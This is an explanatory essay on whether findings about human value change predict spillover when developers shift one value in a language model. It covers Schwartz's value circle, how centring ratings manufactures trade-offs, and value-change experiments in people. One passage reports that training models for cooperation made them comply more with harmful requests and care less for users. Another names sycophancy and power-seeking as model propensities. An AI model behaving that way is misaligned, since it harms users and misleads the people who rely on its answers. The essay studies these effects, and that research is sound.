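# What research on human value change predicts about shifting one value in an AI system

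## What it means to shift one value in a person or a language model

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or helping others, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Psychologists have found that when one value becomes more important to a person, related values tend to become more important too, and conflicting ones less important. Some AI researchers now ask whether this pattern also holds in language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers deliberately adjust how these models behave.

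Suppose a developer wants a model to care more about helping people, trains it on examples of helpful conversations, and confirms that its answers have become more helpful. The training may also have changed values or traits that the developer did not target, which is called spillover. If the model changed as people tend to, it would also become more tolerant and less interested in status. But spillover in models can differ from the human pattern. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed language models towards 24 behavioural traits, one at a time. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. The human pattern may still be a good prior, meaning what one expects before testing a particular system,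 or it may depend on features of human life that models lack.

### Values, attitudes and traits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory that most of this research uses. In *Basic Human Values*, he describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, tied to emotion, that people use as standards for judging actions, events and one another. Each person also ranks their values by importance, and this ranking, called a value hierarchy, is often a better guide to behaviour than the rating of any single value.

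In a laboratory game, ninety people in Israel completed a value questionnaire and then chose how to divide money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Those who cooperated gave up a little so that the other person received the most. Among participants who rated benevolence (caring for the people around one) high and power low, 87% cooperated. In every other combination, including high benevolence with high power, the rate was between 35% and 43%. Schwartz notes that this correlation cannot prove that the values caused the choice. But it suggests that a developer who raises one value in a model and leaves a competing value equally high may get less of the wanted behaviour than expected.

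Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023) explains that an attitude is a judgement about a particular object, while a value applies across situations. One value can therefore lie behind many attitudes. In a European survey of more than 35,000 people, respondents who gave more weight to the values of tradition and conformity were less likely to hold the attitude that gay people should be free to live as they wish. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, whereas a value is something a person finds important, so someone can value creativity without being creative. People also cite their values to justify what they do, while a trait can at most explain it.

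### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. A language model has no body and belongs to no group that has to survive, so this derivation doesn't guarantee that the theory applies to language models. However, a model is trained on a great deal of text by people who face all three requirements.

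The ten values are arranged in a value circle, where neighbouring values share a motive. Benevolence, concern for the welfare of people one deals with often, is next to universalism, which extends tolerance and protection to all people and to nature. Both place the interests of others above one's own, and together they form the higher-order group self-transcendence. Universalism is also next to self-direction, the goal of thinking and acting independently, because tolerance and freedom of thought both require an open mind. Self-direction and stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge) share a readiness for new experience and form the group openness to change.

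Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, comes next in the circle. It belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement, the group that contains achievement and power. Achievement means success by social standards, and power means status and control over people and resources, so both concern social esteem. Power is next to security, the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society, because control over events also keeps threats away. Security belongs to the conservation group, along with conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion). All three involve preferring order to change. Conformity and tradition are especially close because both involve putting outside expectations before oneself. Conformity is also next to benevolence, which completes the circle. Both support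 cooperative relationships, although the conforming person cooperates mainly to avoid trouble.

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lies opposite conservation, at right angles to the first pair. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, separating, for example, independence of thought from independence of action. They also described two further divisions behind the order of the values. One splits the circle into a half concerned with growth and a half concerned with protecting the self against threat. The other separates concern with one's own outcomes from concern with outcomes for others. Their data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinction between the nineteen values and most of the predicted order.

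Opposing values such as *freedom* and *obedience* conflict when a person has to act. Their meanings do not contradict each other, and a person can sincerely want both. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. *Research on value development in the school context* (Makarova, Döring and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar conflict in schools, where it is hard to encourage children to outdo their classmates and to be kind to them at the same time, but easier to combine kindness with a love of learning.

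Schwartz (2022) calls conflicts between specific values, such as power and universalism, near-universal. Samples from 67 nations support the overall structure. People in these samples share a pattern of which values go together, even though they differ widely in which values they put first.

### Three kinds of change

Most of the evidence for the circle compares different people at one moment. It shows that people who care a lot about tradition tend to care less about stimulation, but not that a person who comes to care more about tradition will lose interest in stimulation. A developer who intends to change a particular model needs evidence about how values change within an individual.

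Researchers measure value change in several ways, which Bardi and colleagues distinguish. Two of these are change in a group's average and change in the rank order of its members. If every student in a class rates benevolence a point higher after a year, the average rises by a point but the rank order stays the same. The rank order can also change without affecting the average, if some students' ratings rise and others' fall by the same total amount.

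The claim that values move together is about within-person change, which is the change in one individual's values between two times. Group averages can mislead about this. In an earlier study, Krishnan followed business students through university and found that self-enhancement values rose on average while benevolence fell. These averages can't show whether individual students traded one value for the opposing one, because the students who gained in self-enhancement may not have been the ones who lost benevolence. To test the claim, researchers have to measure the same people twice and check whether those whose power values rose most were also those whose benevolence fell most.

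For a language model, the nearest equivalent of within-person change is the difference between the same model before and after an intervention. Comparing two companies' models is more like comparing two people. In experiments on models, unlike most studies of human lives, the researcher can hold everything else fixed and knows exactly what the intervention was.

### How developers change a model, and what "value" can mean for it

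Developers have four main ways to shift a model's behaviour:

- Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer places an instruction, or a few worked examples, ahead of the conversation.
- Imitation fine-tuning is further training on sample answers that display the wanted behaviour. It alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.
- Preference or reward training also alters the weights, but it does so by strengthening answers that a person or another program prefers or scores highly.
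- Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. In a common version, researchers average the difference in activations between answers that express a value and answers that do not, and add that difference back in as the model produces new answers.

The method used to shift a value may affect what else changes. A prompt that asks for kindness gives the model a word with all its usual associations, while a reward for kind answers reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward.

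Researchers can treat a model's value as a stable pattern in the priorities it states and the choices it makes, without assuming that it wants or feels anything. Its value hierarchy is then the order of priority among values that those patterns show. Studies have measured these patterns in different ways. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, counted how often a model choosing between two answers picked the one that fit a given value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to label generated text as aligned with a Schwartz value, opposed to it or neutral. Hunter and colleagues had another language model score answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

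These measures can disagree. A model might rank benevolence first on a questionnaire but write text in which a classifier finds little of it, just as people do not always live by the values they profess. The word "stable" in the definition matters because a pattern that appears under only one wording of a question reflects the wording more than the model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes values that a model expresses without special instruction from values that it expresses because it is prompted to prioritise them. A developer who changes the prompt may change only the second kind.

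The line between values and traits is also harder to draw for models. Psychologists can ask people what they find important and separately observe how they behave, but much of the work on models measures only behaviour. Hunter and colleagues, for example, study what they call propensities, stable dispositions such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or power-seeking, which resemble traits more than goals. Such results are relevant to spillover in general, but less directly to Schwartz's circle.

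### Four predictions

If the human pattern carries over to models, raising one target value should have these effects:

1. Compatible values, those near the target on the circle, rise with it.
2. Opposing values, those across the circle, fall. This is compensatory change.
3. Unrelated values, at about a right angle to the target, stay roughly where they were.
4. The change fades once its cause is gone.

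The predictions about compatible, opposing and unrelated values all follow from the circle if we assume that values change within a person in the same pattern as they differ between people. Bardi and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly and tested it in four long-term studies. They expected it to hold because a person who came to value both conformity and self-direction more would repeatedly feel conflict between the two.

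The circle does not cover how long a change lasts. The prediction that a change will fade comes from studies of life changes and from the idea that people adapt their values to their circumstances. Verkasalo and colleagues found that security became more important to students in Finland after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later returned to its earlier level. They compared different groups of students, so the result describes averages, not individuals. Changes after migration last longer, according to Steinert. This fits the idea of adaptation, since a migrant's new surroundings remain.

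What it means for the cause to be gone depends on how the developer changed the model. A prompt or steering vector acts only while it is in place, so removing it restores the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and they stay changed after the training stops. There is no reason to expect that change to fade unless later training pushes the model back. The comparison with people is therefore weakest for the methods developers use to make lasting changes.

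### A formula for the expected side effects

A simple formula turns the predictions about the circle into numbers:

predicted change in value *j* = *b* × (change in the target value) × cos(angle between *j* and the target)

The cosine is 1 for two values at the same point on the circle, 0 for values at a right angle and −1 for values directly opposite each other. The number *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the other values move in response to the target. If *b* is 0, only the target moves, and if *b* is 1, a value directly opposite the target falls by as much as the target rises. Abootorabi and colleagues use the same cosine to express how closely two values should be related, with twenty values spaced 18 degrees apart.

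Suppose that benevolence rises by one point on a rating scale and that *b* is 0.5, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. With the ten values spaced evenly at 36 degrees, and tradition placed between benevolence and conformity, the formula gives these results:

| Value | Angle from benevolence | Cosine | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism, tradition | 36° | 0.81 | +0.40 |
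| Self-direction, conformity | 72° | 0.31 | +0.15 |
| Stimulation, security | 108° | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Hedonism, power | 144° | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| Achievement | 180° | −1.00 | −0.50 |

No value sits at exactly 90 degrees in this layout, so even the values closest to unrelated move a little. With the four higher-order groups, if self-transcendence rises by a point, self-enhancement falls by half a point, and openness to change and conservation do not move. Either way, the formula makes the other values fall on net. Centring alone, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings, can also produce some net loss.

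The decimals in the table are not very reliable, because Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values but not the angles between them. Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, and that the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most. In the money-sharing game, for instance, power, not achievement, was most strongly associated with refusing to cooperate. Even the order is uncertain in places, since benevolence and universalism swapped positions in about half the samples that used one common questionnaire.

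Small choices about how to space the values around the circle can reverse a prediction. In the original theory, tradition lies outside conformity in the same direction from the centre, which leaves nine directions 40 degrees apart. Security is then 80 degrees from benevolence instead of 108, and its predicted change goes from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.09. A slight rise or fall in security after a rise in benevolence would therefore be almost no evidence for or against the theory. The formula also assumes that neighbouring values gain as readily as opposing values lose, while Bardi and colleagues describe the gains among compatible values as slight. A fairer test would check only whether the changes run in order from most positive beside the target to most negative on the far side of the circle.

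## How ratings and rankings can create a trade-off

Most of what psychologists know about people's values comes from questionnaires, and some ways of asking or scoring the questions make one value's score fall whenever another's rises. A study that uses these methods will show lower scores for other values even if people care about those values as much as before.

### Ratings, rankings and best-worst choices

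In a rating task, people judge each value separately. In the Schwartz Value Survey, they score more than fifty items, such as pleasure or social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, from 0 (not important) to 7 (of extreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) recommended the portraits for a large European survey, partly because people with little schooling had trouble with the abstract list. In both questionnaires, respondents can give every value the top score.

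Rankings remove that freedom, because one value can move up only if others move down. In an older survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, people ranked 18 values by importance and then ranked another 18. If benevolence goes from fifth place to second, the values that were second, third and fourth each drop a place, and everything below fifth stays where it was. The values that drop are the ones that person had ranked just above benevolence, wherever they lie on the circle. This makes the results of an experiment by Maio and colleagues harder to interpret, because it used rankings.

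In a best-worst task, people see small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is usually the number of times they picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, so the scores across all values add up to zero. In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues built a test of this kind for the nineteen refined values and a new one, animal welfare. Their three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, supported the theory.

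Both ratings and rankings have problems. Soutar (2021), in a presentation on best-worst scaling, notes that ratings are easy to use but that people tend to mark most items as important. Ratings often correlate more highly than expected, and in a different pattern from ranked data. Personality tests show a similar difference. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matched tests of both kinds, found lower correlations between traits when people had to choose between statements than when they rated them one by one, though the size of the gap varied considerably.

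### Why researchers centre ratings

Schwartz treats values as relative because most actions serve some values at the expense of others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it leaves less room for hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes depends on how they weigh the first four values against the other three. If they rate all seven equally high, the ratings do little to predict what they will do.

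Centring also removes differences in how people use the rating scale. Some people call nearly everything very important, while others stay near the middle, so two people with the same priorities can give quite different ratings. After centring, someone who rates benevolence 6 and averages 5 gets a score of +1, and so does someone who rates it 4 and averages 3. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores both for comparing people's priorities and for correlating values with other variables. As an alternative, Schwartz describes keeping the original ratings and controlling statistically for each person's average.

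### The arithmetic of centring

Suppose a person rates ten values twice. The second time, benevolence is one point higher and the other nine ratings are the same. The person's average has risen by 0.1, so the centred score for benevolence rises by 0.9 and each of the other nine falls by 0.1, even though their ratings did not change.

Across many people, centring also produces negative correlations. Suppose that the ten values change independently of one another and that the changes in each vary equally from person to person. In the raw ratings, the changes in any two values then have a correlation of zero. The derivation for centred scores takes three steps:

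1. After centring, each person's ten changes add up to zero. The change in benevolence is therefore the negative of the other nine changes added together.
2. It follows that the nine covariances between benevolence and the other values add up to minus the variance of benevolence.
3. Since the ten values are interchangeable in this example, each of the nine covariances is minus one-ninth of that variance. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −1/9.

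For *k* values, the general formula is:

correlation produced by centring = −1/(*k* − 1)

This correlation is −0.11 for ten values and −0.33 for four higher-order groups whose scores add up to zero. If researchers centre ten independent values and then average them into groups, the correlation ranges from −0.25 between two groups of two values to −0.43 between two groups of three. A modest negative correlation between self-transcendence and self-enhancement may therefore be entirely a result of how the scores are calculated.

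Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, proved that the result is the same when all the raw scores correlate equally with one another. ("Ipsative" scores add up to the same total for everyone.) Even if the raw changes in every pair of values correlated at +0.5, the centred changes would correlate at −0.11. Whenever the centred scores have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), whatever the people are like, so only the differences between the pairs' correlations carry information. If a long-term study like that of Bardi and colleagues correlated centred change scores, the baseline would therefore be −0.11 instead of zero.

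Clemans also applied the conversion to the scores of 129 university students on six ability tests. In the raw scores, 14 of the 15 correlations between tests were positive, as expected, because students who do well on one test tend to do well on others. After the conversion, 11 of the 15 were negative. The correlation between vocabulary and mathematics went from +0.34 to −0.44, but the conversion caused this change, so it isn't evidence that learning words makes students worse at mathematics.

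In an invented example, Clemans gave ten people identical scores on one of four attributes. After the conversion, that attribute varied more than the other three, because it now reflected people's differences on them. Similarly, a value that never changed could seem to change a great deal. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994) warn against using factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many scores, on such data. Fixing the total is enough to produce dimensions with two opposing ends, and these obscure any real relations among the measures.

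### Which values fall, and whether they really fall

When the raw rating of one value rises and the others stay the same, centring always lowers the scores of the others, but it doesn't guarantee that the opposing values fall most. The table shows three invented cases, with the values in the same order around the circle as before. Each cell gives the change in the raw rating, then the change in the centred score.

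| Value | Only benevolence rises | Nearly everything rises | Some values rise, others fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.0 → +0.9 | +1.0 → +0.5 | +0.5 → +0.5 |
| Universalism, tradition | 0 → −0.1 | +0.8 → +0.3 | +0.3 → +0.3 |
| Self-direction, conformity | 0 → −0.1 | +0.6 → +0.1 | +0.1 → +0.1 |
| Stimulation, security | 0 → −0.1 | +0.4 → −0.1 | −0.1 → −0.1 |
| Hedonism, power | 0 → −0.1 | +0.2 → −0.3 | −0.3 → −0.3 |
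| Achievement | 0 → −0.1 | 0 → −0.5 | −0.5 → −0.5 |

When only benevolence rises, the centred scores of all the other values fall by the same amount, so they show no circular pattern. If a study finds that centred losses grow steadily with distance from benevolence on Schwartz's circle, centring alone cannot explain it, and the result supports the order that Schwartz predicts. But the result does not show whether anyone came to care less about achievement. The last two columns have identical centred scores, although achievement fell by half a point in one and did not fall in the other.

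Raw ratings can also mislead, because they can hide a real trade-off. The raw changes in the last two columns differ by exactly half a point for every value. If someone's priorities shifted as in the last column, but they rated everything half a point higher the second time, their raw changes would match the middle column. A person's mood or way of using the scale can easily differ between two surveys, which is a good argument for centring ratings in studies of change.

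The argument against centring is that people with high average ratings may be more guided by values in general, as Borg and Bardi (2016) suggest in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered*. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, those with higher average ratings felt more positive about themselves (a correlation of 0.24) and had a stronger sense of direction in life (0.22). Centring cut the correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. People also rated their own well-being, so a habit of giving high ratings might explain part of these correlations. However, such a habit might have been expected to affect all the answers, and average ratings were only weakly related to how religious people were or how often they met friends.

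Centring can also exaggerate a real opposition. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated with agreeableness (the personality trait of being kind and cooperative) at −0.57 in centred ratings and −0.25 in raw ones.

Whether centred or uncentred scores are more accurate depends on why people's ratings tend to rise and fall together. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated data in which the true values were known. When an unwanted common influence raised or lowered all of a person's ratings, centring recovered the true values better, except where the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudnev (2020) found that uncentred scores were biased when the common influence was large or when the values were negatively correlated. Rudnev concluded that no general advice is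 possible. In real data, a shared response habit and a real positive link between values both produce positive correlations, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### The circle without centring

If centring can create opposition, it might also have created the value circle. Borg and Bardi tested this by analysing six samples with and without centring. They used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with highly correlated values close together, and calculated each map's stress, a measure of how badly it fits the data. The circle appeared in both analyses, so it does not depend on centring, though centring makes it rounder. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, centred ratings fitted better in every sample; in the European one, stress was 0.045 for centred ratings and 0.101 for raw ones. When they allowed the values to be placed anywhere on the map, raw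 ratings fitted slightly better in every sample.

Two values can be opposite each other on such a map even though people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other a little higher than average. This is possible because the version of scaling that Borg and Bardi used depends on the order of the correlations and ignores whether they are above or below zero. Between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the raw ratings were positive, depending on the sample. Among 327 British psychology students, all the correlations were positive, with a minimum of 0.05, and the circle still appeared.

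A map built from correlations across people might also fail to describe any individual. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested this in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran using unfolding, which places people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. If the circle holds within individuals, someone close to benevolence should also be fairly close to universalism and far from power. The circle appeared in all five samples, and most individuals fitted it well.

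That study used centred ratings, so Borg and Bardi repeated it with raw ones. For the smallest sample, 69 students in Britain, a two-dimensional map of the raw ratings showed no circle. When they added a third dimension, the circle reappeared in every sample and lay almost entirely in a plane. People's distances from that plane correlated strongly with their average ratings (between −0.76 and −0.87), so the third dimension mostly captured the information that centring removes. The circle thus describes how one person's priorities fit together at a given moment, but does not by itself show that those priorities will change along the same lines.

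Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare the meanings of values instead of rating their importance. Participants did this by, for instance, scoring the similarity of pairs from 0 to 100 or sorting values into piles. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle, both across participants and within individual participants. Neither centring nor a habit of calling everything important can explain this match. But similarity of meaning only weakly predicts how close two values are in importance. In an earlier study that Coelho and colleagues cite, the correlation between a pair's judged similarity and its gap in importance was −0.26.

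### The same choice in tests of language models

Researchers who test a language model before and after an intervention must also choose between relative and absolute measures. In a forced-choice test, the model might pick between an answer that expresses benevolence and one that expresses power. Each additional choice of benevolence means one fewer for power, so the test cannot show whether the model values power less in absolute terms. Hontangas (2016), in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, notes that scores with a fixed total are considered suitable only for comparisons within one respondent. They can show that a model ranks benevolence above power, but not that it values power less than an earlier version did. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each value separately against answers that merely lack it, because all the scores can then rise together.

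Rating scales can show an absolute fall if the model uses the scale the same way before and after training. Training might make it give higher numbers to everything, much as a person's use of a questionnaire can change between surveys. Separate scores from a judge, such as the second model Hunter and colleagues used, don't rely on the model's description of itself. If the judge and its instructions stay the same, a lower score for power means that the judge found less of it in the text. Having the judge score one value at a time is safer, because it may compare the values if it sees them all together.

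Centring judge scores, as some measures of how steering one value affects others do, brings back the built-in losses. If researchers publish the raw scores, readers can centre them and check both versions, which they can't do from the centred scores alone.

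## Experiments that change one value in people

The most direct way to test whether values change together is to change one and compare people's answers before and after. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, but for about forty years they mostly measured only the values they were trying to change.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

In 1966 Rokeach and colleagues at Michigan State University began a long series of experiments on lasting changes in values, attitudes and behaviour. Other social psychologists usually tried to change people's minds by getting them to act against their attitudes, or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Rokeach instead pointed out a contradiction among a person's values that the person had not noticed. He thought values were a better target than attitudes because people have thousands of attitudes but only a few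 dozen values, and those values shape both attitudes and behaviour.

In a well-known experiment, participants ranked 18 values, and the experimenter then discussed where they had placed *freedom* and *equality*. The experimenter told people who had ranked freedom high and equality low that they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and added that opponents of civil rights showed the widest gap between the two. Participants unhappy with this picture of themselves could correct it by ranking equality higher. Those who had this discussion were more likely than a control group to change how they ranked the two values.

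Some of these changes lasted. Hollen, who worked in the same research programme, cited Rokeach's findings of changes that persisted for a year or more. In Hollen's own experiment, a persuasive message raised the value *a world of beauty*, which was still higher a month later. Behaviour could change too. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The researchers had already found that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness. The self-confrontation group lost more weight than the others over two months and kept it off for another year. The researchers attributed this to a rise in wisdom relative to happiness, which could mean that wisdom rose, that happiness fell, or both.

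In *The great American values test*, Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984) extended this work to television to influence the beliefs and behaviour of a whole audience.

Rokeach expected values other than the targeted ones to change too, but his theory gave no way to predict which ones or in what direction. Researchers can make those predictions using Schwartz's circle, which came later.

### A test of the whole circle

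In 2009, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, reported what they believed was the first experiment to make and test such predictions. They randomly assigned 175 students at Cardiff University to five groups. Each student began by ranking 16 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, four from each higher-order group. Students in four of the groups then went through these steps:

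1. They saw what the researchers said was the average ranking by students at their university. The researchers had invented it. In the self-transcendence condition, the top four places went to loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. In the other three conditions, they went to four values from self-enhancement, openness to change or conservation.
2. They wrote down their peers' top four values and their own, and looked for similarities and differences.
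3. They read a paragraph about what people with these priorities are like, and then explained in their own words why students at Cardiff held them. Most simply paraphrased the paragraph.
4. They ranked 16 new values, again four from each higher-order group.

The fifth group served as a control. In place of the first three steps, these students memorised technical terms from a passage about memory.

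The new list included forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness for self-transcendence, and authority, capability, influence and wealth for self-enhancement. None of these values had appeared in the invented ranking, so students could not copy it. Even a rise in the target group of values was therefore a spillover from the four values the researchers had promoted to four others with the same motive.

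The researchers left out nine students who suspected that the study was about value change. The table shows the results for the rest. Each figure is the average number of places that a group of values gained or lost between the two rankings.

| Condition | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence promoted | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
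| Self-enhancement promoted | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness promoted | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation promoted | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| Control | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In all four conditions, the promoted group of values rose and the opposing group fell, and both changes differed clearly from those among control participants. Changes in the two unrelated groups of values never differed significantly from the control. The pattern was least clear when openness was promoted. Conservation fell by 1.76 places, but the unrelated groups also fell by 0.30 and 0.49.

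### How much of the result came from the method

Because the students ranked the values, the four changes in each row have to add up to about zero. When self-transcendence rose by 2.34 places, the other three groups had to fall by about that much in total, or 0.78 each if they shared the loss evenly. Instead, self-enhancement fell by 2.60, openness barely moved and conservation rose slightly. Ranking forced some values to fall, but it did not require the opposing values to take almost all of the loss. Maio and colleagues make the same point in defence of their result.

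The invented rankings also treated the opposing values much like the unrelated ones. The promoted values took places 1 to 4, leaving the other twelve in places 5 to 16, which average 10.5. The researchers gave the opposing values an average place of 10.5 and each unrelated group an average of 10 or 11. The ranking therefore gave students no reason to think that caring peers value wealth less than an exciting life or good manners. A student who merely absorbed the peers' priorities would have lowered all three groups by similar amounts.

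Another possibility is that self-enhancement values fell only because students had ranked them just above the values that moved up. This is less likely because self-transcendence fell by 2.49 places in the reverse condition, when the researchers promoted self-enhancement. If all students had ranked the values in the same order, the two groups of values could not each have been just above the other. But students ranked them differently, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

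Ranking did affect the size of the drop, because if the unrelated values keep their places, the opposing values must lose as much as the target gains. Compared with the control group, self-transcendence gained 2.40 places and self-enhancement lost 2.35. In the formula for expected side effects, that would make *b* almost 1, the largest value allowed. But this figure follows from that constraint, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with ratings. The rankings also can't show whether the students cared less about wealth and authority in absolute terms.

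Peer pressure is a more serious problem. The students had just learned what their fellow students supposedly admired and had written a justification of it, so some may have wanted to fit in or to give the researchers the answers they seemed to expect. A student who wanted to appear caring could rate wealth and authority lower without any change in motives. Because people's understanding of what the values mean has roughly the same circular structure as their priorities, such self-presentation could produce the whole pattern. However, few students guessed the purpose of the study. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet studied the second list in students, so there was no peer ranking to match.

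The paragraph in the third step may have helped to raise the compatible values. In the self-transcendence condition, it described people who want to understand and tolerate others and to protect their welfare, which comes close to naming broad-mindedness and social justice, two values on the second list. The paragraph did not mention wealth, authority or influence, so the fall in self-enhancement is better evidence of a link between values than the rise in self-transcendence is.

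The students ranked the second list in the same session, and the researchers did not test them again. Maio and colleagues note that in earlier work, self-confrontation had changed the targeted values for more than six months, but it is unknown whether the opposing values stay lower. All the participants were British undergraduates, and about four in five were women.

The experiment also seems to lack a direct replication. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory, last searching the literature in June 2022. Of the attempts they list to change the importance of values, only the Cardiff study used self-confrontation. The clearest demonstration that changing one value in people moves the rest in a circular pattern therefore depends on 166 students and one procedure.

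### Bringing a value to mind

Maio and colleagues also ran four experiments that measured behaviour, not how important people considered a value. They primed the value by bringing it to mind through a seemingly unrelated task. Behaviour has an advantage over rankings as a measure because people can do more of one thing without doing less of another. For example, someone who works hard at a puzzle can still offer to help afterwards.

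In the experiment that used this advantage best, 112 students memorised and sorted words. Each group's words included either achievement values such as *ambitious*, benevolence values such as *helpful*, or the names of foods. The students then had five minutes to find 24 words hidden in a grid of letters, and afterwards the experimenter asked them to volunteer for unpaid research. Compared with students who sorted foods, those who sorted achievement words found more hidden words and offered less time. Those who sorted benevolence words offered more time and found fewer hidden words, though the difference in words found was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

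The other three experiments concerned openness and conservation, and their results were weaker:

- *Cleanliness.* The researchers gave 58 students a leaky pen and sticky crayons. Students primed with security reached for wipes or a new pen sooner than students primed with self-direction.
- *Curiosity.* In a quiz with 60 students, those primed with self-direction asked to learn more of the answers they had not known (46%) than those primed with security (24%).
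- *Modesty.* Among 116 students, priming tradition made people less likely to claim that they had fewer faults than average, and priming stimulation made them more likely to. Neither prime affected how they rated their good qualities.

In the experiments on cleanliness and curiosity, neither prime differed significantly from the control condition. Comparing two opposing primes can't show whether one raised the behaviour, the other lowered it, or both. None of the four experiments primed unrelated values, so they did not test the prediction that those values would stay the same.

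Priming research has also become controversial since 2009, because several well-known effects failed to replicate. In *Priming Behavior*, a 2023 meta-analysis, Dai, Yang and colleagues combined 351 studies that compared a prime with a neutral control. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.37, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The estimate held up when they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But they cite an earlier meta-analysis of money priming that found significant effects in published and unpublished reports, though not in preregistered ones, where researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods in advance.

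The achievement and benevolence results look suspiciously large. Calculated from the reported means and spreads, the gains in the matching behaviour were about *d* = 1.0 for achievement and 1.2 for benevolence, roughly three times the average that Dai and colleagues found. With about 36 students in each condition, chance could have inflated these gains considerably. The meta-analysis makes it plausible that priming a value affects behaviour, but the evidence that it also suppresses behaviour serving the opposing value still comes mostly from these small experiments.

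### Raising concern for others for longer than a session

In their review, Russo and colleagues describe a gentler, thirty-minute procedure that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) designed to make Israeli students care more about others. The students read evidence that focusing on other people has benefits and that most people are kinder than commonly thought. They went through a checklist of everyday helpful acts and wrote about a time when they had helped someone. Finally, they wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important, which meant coming up with arguments that could also persuade themselves. A control group did similar exercises about personality.

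In an experiment with 36 students, the procedure raised self-transcendence by *d* = 0.53. In another, with 46 students, it made helpful behaviour more likely (*d* = 0.64). In a third, with 58 students, self-transcendence was still higher after four weeks (*d* = 0.43). The groups were small, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But after four weeks, the students were probably not just repeating what they had read during the experiment.

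These experiments used rating questionnaires, on which one value can rise without others falling. Russo and colleagues do not count them among the experiments that affected opposing values. Arieli and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that researchers can raise people's concern for others for some weeks, but little evidence about how this affects the value people place on power and achievement.

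The literature as a whole has the same gap. Of the 25 experiments in the review, 14 aimed only at self-transcendence, and four looked at change across the entire value system. Russo and colleagues name just three studies in which the manipulation also affected values opposite the target. One is the Cardiff experiment, and the other two support the circle less directly than they may appear to.

In Germany, Döring and Hillbrink (2015) showed scenes from the film *Into the Wild* to pupils aged 13 to 15, while a control group did a puzzle. Stimulation, self-direction and universalism became more important to the pupils who saw the film, and conservation became less important (*d* = 0.53), as the circle predicts. However, the film is about a young man who gives up a conventional life, so it may have made the pupils less attached to convention directly rather than by making them value independence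 more.

Bain and colleagues told participants either that a value, such as helpfulness or power, was part of human nature or that it was a product of society. Participants rated the value as more important than its opposite if they read that it was natural, and less important than its opposite if they read that it was social. The description therefore affected the gap between the two values, but participants rated them only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that the opposing value fell.

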